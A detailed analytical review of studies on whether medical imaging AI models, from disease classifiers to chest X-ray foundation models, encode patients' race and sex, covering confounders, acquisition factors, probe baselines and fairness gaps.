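The researchers then built training sets in which race and sex were correlated to varying degrees. These ranged from sets where men made up half of both the White and the non-White patients to sets where every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman. As the skew increased, the AUC for predicting whether a patient was White rose to about 0.85, close to the network's AUC for sex. Skewing the sets by age had much the same effect. In the reverse experiment, the AUC for predicting sex stayed between 0.81 and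 0.83 as the racial mix changed.

This shows that a network can use a confounder to predict race, but the extreme case reveals little about ordinary data. When all White patients are men and all others are women, race and sex are the same label, and a network that has learned only sex will appear to predict race as long as the test patients are skewed in the same way. Real differences are much smaller. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men. If a yes-or-no characteristic occurs in a share p of one group and a smaller share q of another, knowing it perfectly gives

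AUC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2

which here is 0.52. Sex by itself therefore explains very little. Duffy and colleagues' own result agrees: matching the groups by sex lowered the AUC for White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57.

Many small differences between the groups could still add up. Cedars-Sinai's records list chronic kidney disease for 41% of the Black group and 25% of the White group, and the rates of several other conditions differ too. Duffy and colleagues found that a patient's list of diagnoses alone distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai videos did. Confounders are therefore a convincing explanation for most of the signal in heart ultrasound.

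They are less convincing for chest X-rays, where records gave 0.65 and images 0.99 at Emory. Duffy and colleagues say they can't generalise their findings to other kinds of scan. The difference may come from what each scan shows. An ultrasound video of the heart includes little of the surrounding body, where Lee and colleagues found most of the race cue in heart MRI. Duffy and colleagues also reduced their videos to 112 × 112 pixels, which would remove some fine detail.

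### The case for image acquisition

A network could also learn race from how staff take X-rays, if the machine, exposure, patient position or image processing differs between groups. William Lotter argues this in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Sutariya and Petersen cite Lotter's paper for the finding that technical factors such as view position contribute heavily to race prediction, so they left side views out of their own data.

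View position is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. Staff usually image patients back to front if they can stand and front to back if they are in bed. Lotter also reports that mitigating the acquisition factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, in which a model misses disease more often in some groups than in others.

Patients X-rayed in bed, from front to back, tend to be sicker, so a network trained to detect disease may learn to give front-to-back images higher scores. If a hospital takes more standing X-rays of one group than of another, even among equally ill patients, the network will miss more disease in the first group without recognising anyone's race. Using a separate cut-off for each view would narrow the gap between the groups.

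However, view position cannot explain the whole race signal. Even if a hospital took 80% of one group's X-rays in bed and only 40% of another's, view position alone would give an AUC of only 0.70 by the formula above. Reaching 0.98 would require many acquisition differences together, or other cues as well.

Gichoya and colleagues tested acquisition differently, by training networks on chest X-rays and mammograms from a single type of equipment and from a single hospital location. The networks still predicted race well. They add that MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert patients were all scanned in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race", but Lotter's result casts doubt on that presumption. The single-machine and single-site tests make differences between machines and hospitals an unlikely explanation. They don't rule out view position or exposure, because a single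 hospital takes several views and staff can run one machine at many settings. The tests on other hospitals' scans don't rule these out either.

Brightness is another possible link to acquisition. Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, who predicted race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their positions. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in average pixel values (an AUC of 0.50), so the cue must be in the distribution of shades. That distribution depends on exposure and processing, but also on how much fat, muscle and bone the X-rays pass through, so the result could reflect differences in either acquisition or anatomy.

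Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *RadDiff* that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. They trained a network that classified X-rays as coming from Asian, Black or White patients with about 75% accuracy, and selected those it labelled White or Asian with over 95% confidence. They then used RadDiff, a system built from language and vision models, to describe how the two sets differed. It listed medical devices, such as implanted ports and breathing tubes, as more common in the White set. Seven of the top ten differences it listed for the Asian set concerned normal findings.

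This evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers didn't match the patients for illness, and they didn't test whether the network still worked without the devices. RadDiff also describes X-rays in the vocabulary of radiology reports, so it is unlikely to identify a cue that radiologists don't recognise. On the researchers' own benchmark, its first answer was right 47% of the time.

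In brain MRI, acquisition seems to matter less. Avci and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a participant was Black or White. Networks trained on anatomy images had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.71 for networks trained on contrast numbers. When each network was tested on a different dataset, the anatomy networks scored 0.82 to 0.99, while most of the contrast networks fell to about 0.50, which is chance. The anatomy images still contained some information about acquisition, since they could be used to identify which of 15 scanner groups had produced a scan 42.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The samples were also small, with only 84 Black participants in one dataset, and "anatomy" here includes any effects of age and illness on the brain.

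In tissue slides, skin pigment is a more specific biological candidate. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* reports earlier work by the same team, in which race remained predictable from skin samples after controlling for differences in disease. Some of the signal came from the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, and the researchers consider pigment a plausible reason. Chest X-rays don't obviously show skin pigment, so this cue probably doesn't apply to them.

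### What remains unexplained

Illness, body size and acquisition probably each contribute to the race signal in chest X-rays, but nobody has shown that together they produce AUCs of 0.98. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* says the explanation is unknown and suggests that disease severity and general health may contribute. Severity is a reasonable candidate because the 14 disease labels don't record it, but it would have to be visible even in scans labelled "no finding", where the AUC hardly changed.

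The high-pass results are the most puzzling, because networks trained on these images still predict race even though the images contain no recognisable anatomy. The cue could be a real difference in tissue texture, or it could be image noise or digital sharpening, both of which can vary with exposure and therefore with body size. Gichoya and colleagues mostly controlled for one factor at a time, so their tests can't separate these possibilities. A stronger test would compare patients of different races who match on machine, view, exposure, body size and severity of illness all at once, with enough scans left to train a network.

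## Do models trained only to detect disease encode sex and ethnicity?

Models trained only to detect disease do encode sex and race. Probes that predict these attributes from the features of such models for chest X-rays typically reach AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 for sex and 0.77 to 0.86 for race, where chance is 0.5. Networks trained directly to predict these attributes reach about 1.00 for sex and 0.97 for race.

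Disease training may not contribute much to this encoding. Probes detect sex and ethnicity almost as well from the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs. This casts some doubt on the conclusion of the first team to probe a disease model for race, which was that such models probably learn to recognise it.

### The first probe test

Banerjee and colleagues ran this test in 2021 on MIMIC-CXR, in three steps:

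1. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect the collection's 14 disease labels. The network started with weights from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs labelled by what they show. It received no race labels.
2. They removed the prediction layer and froze the backbone.
3. They trained a new prediction layer to predict from the features whether a patient was Asian, Black or White, and tested it on scans they had held back.

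They reasoned that if this worked, the disease model had "implicitly learned to recognize racial information". The AUCs were 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients.

The researchers then repeated the test with a network trained to identify which of 1,509 patients an X-ray belonged to. A probe on its features predicted race with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90. This result is hard to interpret because the network can only identify patients it was trained on, so the same people must appear in its training and test scans. If the race probe used the same split, it could have identified a patient and predicted the race it had learned for that person.

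The disease model might have had the same problem. The preprint describes the split for both networks only as random, with 80% of the data for training, and doesn't specify whether each patient's images were kept together. MIMIC-CXR has nearly six images per patient, so splitting by image would put many patients in both the training and held-out data, which could raise the AUC.

The AUCs show that the features contain information about race, but not that training to detect disease introduced it or that the prediction layer uses it. They therefore don't directly support either part of Banerjee and colleagues' conclusion that deep learning models "are likely to learn unintended cues related to race" and to rely on them when making decisions.

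The table of experiments in the 2022 journal article by Gichoya and colleagues doesn't list this test, but the test became the starting point for later work, including a detailed reply from Glocker and colleagues.

### Choosing a baseline

A probe can easily exceed the obvious baseline, an AUC of 0.5, because it is itself trained on race labels, often tens of thousands of them, and only needs some weighted sum of the features to vary with race. Even an untrained backbone can produce such features.

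To see why, suppose an X-ray consists of two measurements, the brightness of the lungs (a) and of the shoulders (b), and only b differs between two groups of patients. An untrained network mixes them with arbitrary weights:

f₁ = 0.3·a + 0.8·b

f₂ = −0.5·a + 0.2·b

Neither feature isolates b, but a linear probe can, because 0.5·f₁ + 0.3·f₂ = 0.46·b, so the probe would do exactly as well on these two features as on b itself. A real untrained network loses information in its many layers, so a probe does worse, but it can still do better than chance.

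Glocker and colleagues therefore ran the same probe on several DenseNet-121 backbones that differed only in their training. One had random weights. Another had only its ImageNet weights and had never processed a medical image. Two were disease models, one trained on all patients and the other on White patients alone. No patient had scans in both the training and test sets. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, an earlier version of the study, give the full results for race:

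| Backbone | CheXpert: White / Asian / Black | MIMIC-CXR: White / Asian / Black |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.73 / 0.68 |
| ImageNet | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.80 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 / 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Trained directly on race | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.98 |

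On CheXpert, the main disease model is within 0.01 of the ImageNet network for every group. The disease models started from ImageNet weights, so the ImageNet row shows what a probe could predict before disease training, and the "all patients" row shows what it could predict afterwards. Training on 76,205 chest X-rays with disease labels made almost no difference to what the probe could predict.

Comparing the main model with the one trained only on White patients tests whether disease models learn race as a shortcut. Everyone in the second model's training data had the same recorded race, so race couldn't help it predict disease. If the main model had learned to tell racial groups apart because that helped with diagnosis, a probe should predict race clearly better from its features than from the second model's, but on CheXpert it doesn't.

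The choice of baseline therefore changes what an AUC means. For Black patients in CheXpert, the main disease model's AUC was 0.78, which compares with the baselines as follows:

| Baseline | AUC | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | +0.28 | Whether the features contain information about race |
| Random weights | 0.67 | +0.11 | What all training adds, on photographs and X-rays |
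| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.00 | What disease training adds |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.79 | −0.01 | What training on several racial groups adds |
| Trained directly on race | 0.97 | −0.19 | How much predictable information the probe misses |

Guessing is a reasonable baseline for testing whether a model contains information about race, which matters if, for example, someone might extract it. But Banerjee and colleagues made a claim about what a network learns from disease training, which requires a comparison with the network's starting weights. They had those weights, since their disease model also started from ImageNet, but the preprint gives no probe result for them.

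The MIMIC-CXR results are slightly more favourable to their claim. Disease training raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.80 for White patients and from 0.78 to 0.81 for Black patients, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. For Asian patients, the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The model trained only on White patients shows most of the same changes, so they probably come mainly from learning about chest X-rays in general. The main model's AUC is still 0.01 higher than that model's for White and Black patients, but this could be due to its larger training set as much as its exposure to other racial groups.

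Banerjee and colleagues report AUCs of 0.84 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients, well above the 0.77 and 0.78 that Glocker and colleagues got from ImageNet features on the same collection. Banerjee and colleagues' disease model may have learned more about race, but they also used larger images (320 pixels across, compared with 224) and may have divided the data by scan. Separating these explanations would require an ImageNet baseline from Banerjee and colleagues' setup.

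### The same test for sex

For sex, Glocker and colleagues replaced the model trained on White patients with one trained only on men. They calculated the AUCs separately within each racial group:

| Backbone | CheXpert: White / Asian / Black | MIMIC-CXR: White / Asian / Black |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.86 / 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.81 / 0.87 |
| ImageNet | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.92 |
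| Disease, men only | 0.94 / 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.89 / 0.94 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.94 |
| Trained directly on sex | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.94 for predicting sex is not strong evidence that a disease model has learned to recognise sex, because an untrained network already gives up to 0.87 and ImageNet features give about 0.92. Disease training adds between 0.00 and 0.03 to the ImageNet figure. A model that saw no X-rays of women during disease training predicts sex nearly as well as the main model.

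The gain is small but fairly consistent. In all six comparisons, the main disease model equals or beats both the ImageNet network and the model trained on men. So disease training may well make sex slightly easier to predict, and training on both sexes may help a little more.

The performance of an untrained baseline depends on the network's design. On CheXpert, the untrained ResNet-34 gave AUCs of 0.65 to 0.70 for sex, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for the untrained DenseNet-121. One likely reason is that ResNet-34 produces 512 features instead of 1,024, so the probe has fewer to combine. An untrained baseline is therefore only informative if it has the same design as the disease model.

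The ImageNet baseline's AUC for sex was more stable, at 0.89 to 0.91. Disease training left the ResNet-34's AUC for sex unchanged for White and Black patients but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.85 for Asian patients. For race, it changed the AUCs from 0.73 to 0.74 (White), 0.77 to 0.76 (Asian) and 0.73 to 0.76 (Black). These results also suggest that disease training has little overall effect, although it can make an attribute slightly easier or harder to predict.

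### What equal AUCs can hide

Two backbones with the same AUC can contain different information. ImageNet training produces general-purpose features for textures, edges and shapes. Disease training probably replaces some of these with features specific to chest X-rays. If the new features carried about as much information about race as the ones they replaced, the AUC would stay the same even though the model had learned something new.

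Shortcut learning is a less likely explanation because models trained only on White patients or only on men ended up with similar AUCs. These models went through the same kind of replacement but had no chance to learn race or sex, respectively, as a shortcut. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because a model trained only on White patients still sees variation in body size, age and bone structure, and may learn features that also differ between racial groups.

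A disease model can use information about race even if its backbone already encoded that information before disease training. Suppose one ImageNet feature happens to be higher for Black patients, who have pleural effusion less often in both collections. Disease training could give that feature a negative weight for effusion without changing the backbone. The probe's AUC would be the same before and after, but the model would now use information about race. The baselines therefore weaken the claim that disease models learn to recognise race, but they can't rule out that the models use it.

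### Training on disease, sex and race together

Glocker and colleagues also trained a multitask model, which has one backbone and separate prediction layers for disease, sex and race. All three sets of labels shape the backbone, so training directly favors keeping information about sex and race.

The multitask model predicted race with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 and sex with an AUC of 1.00, about as well as networks trained on either task alone. On average, its AUCs were about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex than those of the probes on the disease model. It detected disease almost as well as the ordinary disease model. On CheXpert, for example, its AUC for "no finding" was 0.86, compared with 0.87.

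Glocker and colleagues therefore suggest that information about sex and race may not help with detecting disease. The probes on the ordinary model do clearly worse than the multitask model at recognising sex and race. They use this result to argue against another explanation, that the ordinary model already recognises both so well that adding the labels makes no difference.

The reply counters the claim that the ordinary model recognises race as well as it possibly could, but it is weaker against the claim that the model recognises race to some degree. An AUC of 0.78 is enough to give one group higher scores on average, and a model could use such a rough signal.

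The unchanged disease AUC is also weak evidence, because race couldn't improve it much. Excluding Asian patients, White patients account for 87% of MIMIC-CXR scans with pleural effusion and 78% of those without. Race alone would therefore predict effusion with an AUC of only about 0.55. Adding race to a model that already reaches 0.90 from the image would probably change the AUC very little, even if the model used it fully.

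Glocker and colleagues' tables suggest that the disease scores did change. They set each model's cut-off so that 20% of all patients without the condition got a false positive, then calculated error rates for each group:

| Measure | Ordinary disease model | Multitask model |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR: effusions missed, Black patients | 21% | 26% |
| MIMIC-CXR: effusions missed, White patients | 16% | 14% |
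| CheXpert: wrongly labelled "no finding", women | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert: wrongly labelled "no finding", men | 20% | 18% |

The gap in missed effusions between Black and White patients grew from 5 to 12 percentage points, while each group's AUC changed by at most 0.01. This can happen because each group's AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients within that group. If a model lowers every Black patient's effusion score by the same amount, the ranking among Black patients doesn't change, but more of their effusions fall below the shared cut-off.

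These changes don't prove that the multitask model uses race or sex. The change for sex reversed with ResNet-34, where the multitask model wrongly gave "no finding" to 17% of women and 22% of men. That looks more like an arbitrary effect of how each network trained than a pattern in the patients. But the error rates show that disease predictions can change even when AUCs are stable.

### Inspecting the features

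A probe is trained to find whatever combination of features best predicts race, even if that combination accounts for little of the overall difference between scans. Glocker and colleagues also looked for the largest differences between scans in the feature space and asked whether these correspond to sex or race.

The researchers used principal component analysis. Each scan is a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, one per feature. The first principal component is the direction in which these points are most spread out. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. They plotted scans from a CheXpert test set, resampled to balance race, age and disease, along the first four components and coloured the points by disease, sex, race and age.

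For the ordinary disease model, the first component clearly separated scans with pleural effusion from those with no finding. Younger patients tended to be on the "no finding" side. Neither the component plots nor a plot of the model's disease scores showed an obvious pattern for sex or race.

Because faint differences are easy to miss by eye, the researchers also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every point along a component, it compares the share of each group that lies below that point, and it measures the largest difference between the two shares. A small p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the groups had the same distribution. These are the p-values for the ordinary disease model, adjusted for the number of tests:

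| Direction or output | Effusion vs no finding | White vs Asian | Asian vs Black | Black vs White | Men vs women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | <0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Component 2 | 0.010 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Component 3 | <0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Component 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| "No finding" score | <0.0001 | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
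| Effusion score | <0.0001 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.24 |

Unlike for race, none of the tests shows a difference between men and women, even though a probe predicts sex from the same model's features with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95. Sex is therefore easy to extract from the features, but it isn't one of the main ways they vary.

Race is less clearly separate from disease. Glocker and colleagues emphasise the first component, where only one of the three comparisons between racial groups is significant. But the second component, which is also related to disease, though less strongly, distinguishes Black patients from both other groups. The effusion score also differs between Black and White patients, despite the resampling. The model might be using race, or the groups might differ in something the resampling didn't balance, such as how much fluid the patients had.

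In the multitask model, the first component mainly reflects sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. None of the comparisons by race or sex is significant on the second component. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign of their scenario B, in which the tasks share features but have unrelated outputs. But the first component also differs by disease (p < 0.0001), and both disease scores now differ between men and women (p = 0.00085 for "no finding" and 0.034 for effusion).

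This kind of inspection can also miss small differences that affect the model's score. Suppose one feature varies between −10 and 10 with disease, and another between −0.1 and 0.1 with sex. The first principal component would follow the disease feature almost exactly, and sex would not be visible in a plot of it. But if the prediction layer gives the disease feature a weight of 1 and the sex feature a weight of 50, sex changes the score by up to 5 in either direction, half as much as disease.

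Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease models use race, directly or indirectly, but warn that visual inspection may miss weak correlations. They accept that the statistical tests suggest some association between patients' characteristics and the disease predictions. They also note that resampling can't correct wrong disease labels, for instance if doctors systematically misdiagnosed one group.

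### Later studies

The closest replication used mammograms. Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, trained ResNet-34 networks to grade breast density on a four-level scale. Density is a risk factor for breast cancer and not a disease, but the logic of the test is the same. The data came from 23,057 women at Emory University's hospitals. The researchers trained one model on Black women, one on White women and one on both, then tested how well a new prediction layer could tell Black from White women:

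| Backbone | AUC for race | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Density, Black women only | 0.81 | 0.80–0.82 |
| Density, White women only | 0.83 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Density, both groups | 0.79 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Trained directly on race | 0.95 | 0.95–0.96 |

The model trained on both groups has the lowest AUC of the three density models, so training on both groups doesn't seem to have led it to distinguish them. This agrees with the chest X-ray results, but it isn't a fully independent replication because Ben Glocker is an author of both studies.

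Density explains only a little of these AUCs. White women in the test set had somewhat denser breasts on average, but the four density grades alone would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of only about 0.57. The features must therefore contain other information related to race. Khara and colleagues didn't test an untrained or ImageNet-pretrained backbone, so it is unclear how much of this information came from density training.

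Sutariya and Petersen obtained a much lower AUC for race from a chest X-ray disease model. They took a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on MIMIC-CXR and froze it. Over five repetitions, the average AUC for race was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. Both averages are lower than the 0.67 to 0.73 that Glocker and colleagues got from an untrained network on MIMIC-CXR.

The AUC of 0.64 doesn't show that this disease model encodes less about race than a random network. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. They also built the MIMIC-CXR test set with equal numbers of examples of each disease label from every group, which makes illness less useful for predicting race. Any of these choices could lower the AUC for every backbone. We would need an untrained or ImageNet baseline on the same data to tell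 whether disease training added or removed information about race.

The missing baseline also affects their main experiment, in which they cropped each image to a box around the lungs, hoping to remove cues to race. With cropped images, the AUC for race on CheXpert fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for disease stayed at 0.74. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC for race didn't change. They correctly interpret the CheXpert result as a reduction in racial encoding. They also describe cropping as a way to reduce shortcut learning, which is harder to establish. Cropping removes information from the image itself, so a probe on an untrained network might do worse too.

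Other studies support the finding that disease models encode these attributes. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extends it from chest X-rays to eye and skin images. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.93 for sex and 0.77 for race from the features of a chest X-ray model, and correctly concludes that the model encodes demographic information without having been trained to. But these AUCs are almost the same as those Glocker and colleagues found for ImageNet features, so they are not evidence that disease training caused the encoding.

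Linear probes can also miss information. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) removed linear demographic information from frozen chest X-ray features and found that nonlinear probes still recovered some demographic signal. Glocker and colleagues' baselines use linear probes, so they can't show whether disease training adds information that only nonlinear probes can detect.

Differences in error rates between groups should also be compared with those from an untrained backbone. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found that false positive rates differed between racial groups even when they built the disease classifier on an untrained backbone. A gap in error rates therefore doesn't show that the backbone has learned to recognise race.

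There is very little evidence on whether disease models encode ethnicity as distinct from race. Sutariya and Petersen include Hispanic patients but give a single AUC for all four groups, so their results don't show how well a probe identifies Hispanic patients.

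## Do foundation models encode more than disease classifiers?

Some foundation models encode sex more strongly than disease classifiers do, with AUCs close to 1.0. There is little sign of a difference for race. Probes on chest X-ray foundation models mostly reach AUCs of about 0.67 to 0.83, compared with 0.77 to 0.86 for disease classifiers. These ranges are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different patients, images and probes.

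### What pretraining rewards

A disease classifier learns from labels such as CheXpert's 14 observations. Many foundation models learn in one of two other ways.

Image-text pretraining uses scans and their radiology reports. One network turns the scan into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the report. Training makes each scan's numbers more similar to those of its own report and less similar to those of other reports. The scan's numbers therefore only need to capture what distinguishes one report from another. Researchers call models trained this way CLIP-type models, after an early model trained on photographs and captions.

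Self-supervised pretraining can use images alone. DINOv2, one such method, trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student receives small crops of an image and has to match the features that the teacher computes from a larger view. It also has to predict the teacher's features for patches that are hidden from it. Information about the patient's body should help with both tasks, because the shape of one part of a chest gives clues about the rest.

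In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) expected image-only training to keep more information about patients than image-text training. Radiology reports rarely mention sex or weight, and many reports on healthy patients use the same stock phrases. If a healthy woman and a healthy man have identical reports, image-text training doesn't teach the model to distinguish their X-rays.

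RAD-DINO is a model made by continuing DINOv2's training on 838,000 chest X-rays. In a test of linear probes on about 60,000 MIMIC-CXR images with no findings, the probe on RAD-DINO identified sex correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 86.0% for BiomedCLIP and 75.1% for BioViL-T, both image-text models. It was also better at placing patients in one of five BMI groups (71%, compared with 54% and 48%). The test didn't include race.

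These results fit the explanation, but the models also differ in other ways. RAD-DINO takes images 518 pixels across, compared with 224 for BiomedCLIP. Only 222,000 of BiomedCLIP's 15 million training pairs contained X-rays. Pérez-García and colleagues argue that such differences matter less for sex and BMI, which affect broad features such as the width of the fat layer. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

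### Google's chest X-ray model

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison with a disease classifier. It examines Google's CXR Foundation, which was trained first on photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. The reference model, a DenseNet-121 disease classifier, and the CheXpert sample of 127,118 images from 42,884 patients both came from the researchers' earlier study.

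CXR Foundation is an imperfect test of whether foundation models keep more information than disease classifiers, because its developers used disease labels. For the second stage of training, they used a program to label each X-ray as normal or abnormal from its report. They then trained the model to produce similar features for X-rays with the same label and dissimilar features for X-rays with different labels. The results therefore can't show what self-supervised training does. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge this, though they expect to find similar biases in self-supervised models.

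The researchers repeated their earlier analysis of principal components on a balanced sample of 3,000 patients. On each of the first three components, which also differ by disease in both models, they compared men with women and each pair of racial groups. In CXR Foundation, 10 of these 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, compared with 4 of 12 in the reference model. Men and women differed on all of the first four components in CXR Foundation and on none in the reference model. The first three components accounted for 37% of the variation in CXR Foundation's features and 53% in the reference model's. The researchers take this as a sign that CXR Foundation captures more information unrelated to disease.

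Glocker and colleagues conclude that CXR Foundation "encodes protected characteristics more strongly" than the reference model, but their tests support only the narrower claim that sex and race are more prominent in its features. They didn't train probes for this study, and their earlier probes predicted sex well from the reference model even though sex isn't prominent in that model's features.

They also trained three disease classifiers on CXR Foundation's features: a single linear layer and two small neural networks. They measured performance with Youden's J, the share of ill patients a model detects minus the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. Each classifier's cut-off gave 20% false positives overall. Compared with each classifier's average over all groups, J was:

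- 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding"
- 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion

These are relative falls. If a classifier detects 80% of effusions on average, with a 20% false positive rate, J is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. An 11% fall brings J to about 0.53, equivalent to detecting 73% of effusions at the same false positive rate. The gaps were larger than in the reference model, which also performed better overall.

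However, the reference model had the advantage that its whole backbone was trained on CheXpert images. CXR Foundation stayed frozen because Google provides only its features, not its weights. Glocker and colleagues accept that freezing may explain part of the difference. The study also doesn't show that the sex and race differences in the features caused the gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues found gaps between racial groups even with an untrained backbone.

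Google's developers don't appear to have published a direct reply. The closest is *Fairness of AI Models in Vector Embedded Chest X-Ray Representations* (2024) by Bahre, Hamidi and colleagues, including Andrew Sellergren of Google Health, who led the paper that introduced the model. They tested disease classifiers built on precomputed features from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. These classifiers generally detected disease better and had smaller gaps in diagnosis rates, the opposite of what Glocker and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that "reduced demographic signals" in the features may have helped.

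Three of the same researchers then worked on *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* (2025), which stresses how much demographic information remains. Santos, Marzullo and colleagues trained small neural networks on features from CXR Foundation and BiomedCLIP. The networks could reliably predict age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type for patients who weren't in the training data. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because features can contain less demographic information than the images and still contain a lot.

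Santos and colleagues also ranked the features by how much they affected the demographic predictions, removed the top 10%, 20% or 50%, and retrained the probes. Even after they removed half, the AUC for sex fell by less than 0.01. Disease predictions hardly changed either. They conclude that demographic information is spread redundantly across the features.

That is a good reason not to rely on deleting individual features, but it doesn't show that pretraining made demographic information unusually robust. Redundancy is normal when a network spreads a few properties of an image across many features. CXR Foundation produces 1,376 features per image. If several hundred vary slightly with body shape, a new probe can recover sex from those that remain after the deletion. An untrained network might show the same pattern, but Santos and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

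### How the choice of probe changes the answer

The same features can seem to encode race or not, depending on the probe. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested three kinds of probe on six image-text models with MIMIC-CXR images:

| Model | Sex: linear / nearest neighbours / neural network | Race: linear / nearest neighbours / neural network |
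|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 / 0.71 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.55 / 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.79 / 0.62 / 0.88 | 0.45 / 0.54 / 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 / 0.56 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 / 0.82 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.62 / 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 / 0.65 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.53 / 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 / 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.55 / 0.80 |

A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts race at close to chance for every model except MedImageInsight, while a small neural network predicts it with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.80.

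For each scan, a nearest-neighbour probe finds the training scans with the most similar features overall and predicts their most common category. If illness and body position account for most of the differences between scans, a Black patient's nearest neighbours will be patients of any race with similar illnesses and positions. The probe therefore measures how prominent race is in the features, much like a plot of principal components. Sourget and colleagues also made such plots and saw no clear pattern by sex or race.

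A linear probe can give a large weight to a small difference, but it can't use information that depends on how features combine. Suppose two features are each either 1 or −1, and they have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. Neither feature alone predicts sex, and any weighted sum of the two gives an AUC of 0.5. A small neural network can learn to check whether the signs match and reach an AUC of 1.0.

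Other results suggest that the linear probes in the table worked badly, so the table is weak evidence that several models encode race nonlinearly. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used a linear probe on CheXzero, and reports an AUC of 0.92 for sex on 480 MIMIC-CXR images balanced by age, sex and race. Sourget and colleagues got 0.75 with a linear probe and 0.93 with a neural network. Yang and colleagues took features from the layer before the last, which may explain some of the difference.

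BioViL-T shows a similar discrepancy. Pérez-García and colleagues' linear probe identified sex with 75% accuracy. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83, well above the 0.65 in the table. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, linear and neural-network probes on unaltered features differed by about 0.02 or less for sex and race. That study first rescaled all the features to a common range. Without rescaling, a linear probe can train very slowly, which may have happened here.

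Yang and colleagues also ran the human comparison that Gichoya and colleagues didn't. Three radiologists with over ten years of experience judged the same 480 X-rays. They did fairly well on sex but barely better than guessing on race, while the probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The result supports the common belief that radiologists can't see race in a chest X-ray, although three readers is a small sample and none had practised the task.

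The most relevant probe depends on how someone will use the features. A hospital that adds one linear layer for diagnosis can use only the information a linear probe could find. Two of Glocker and colleagues' three classifiers had hidden layers, so they could also have used nonlinear information. For privacy, success with any type of probe matters, because an attacker can choose the best one.

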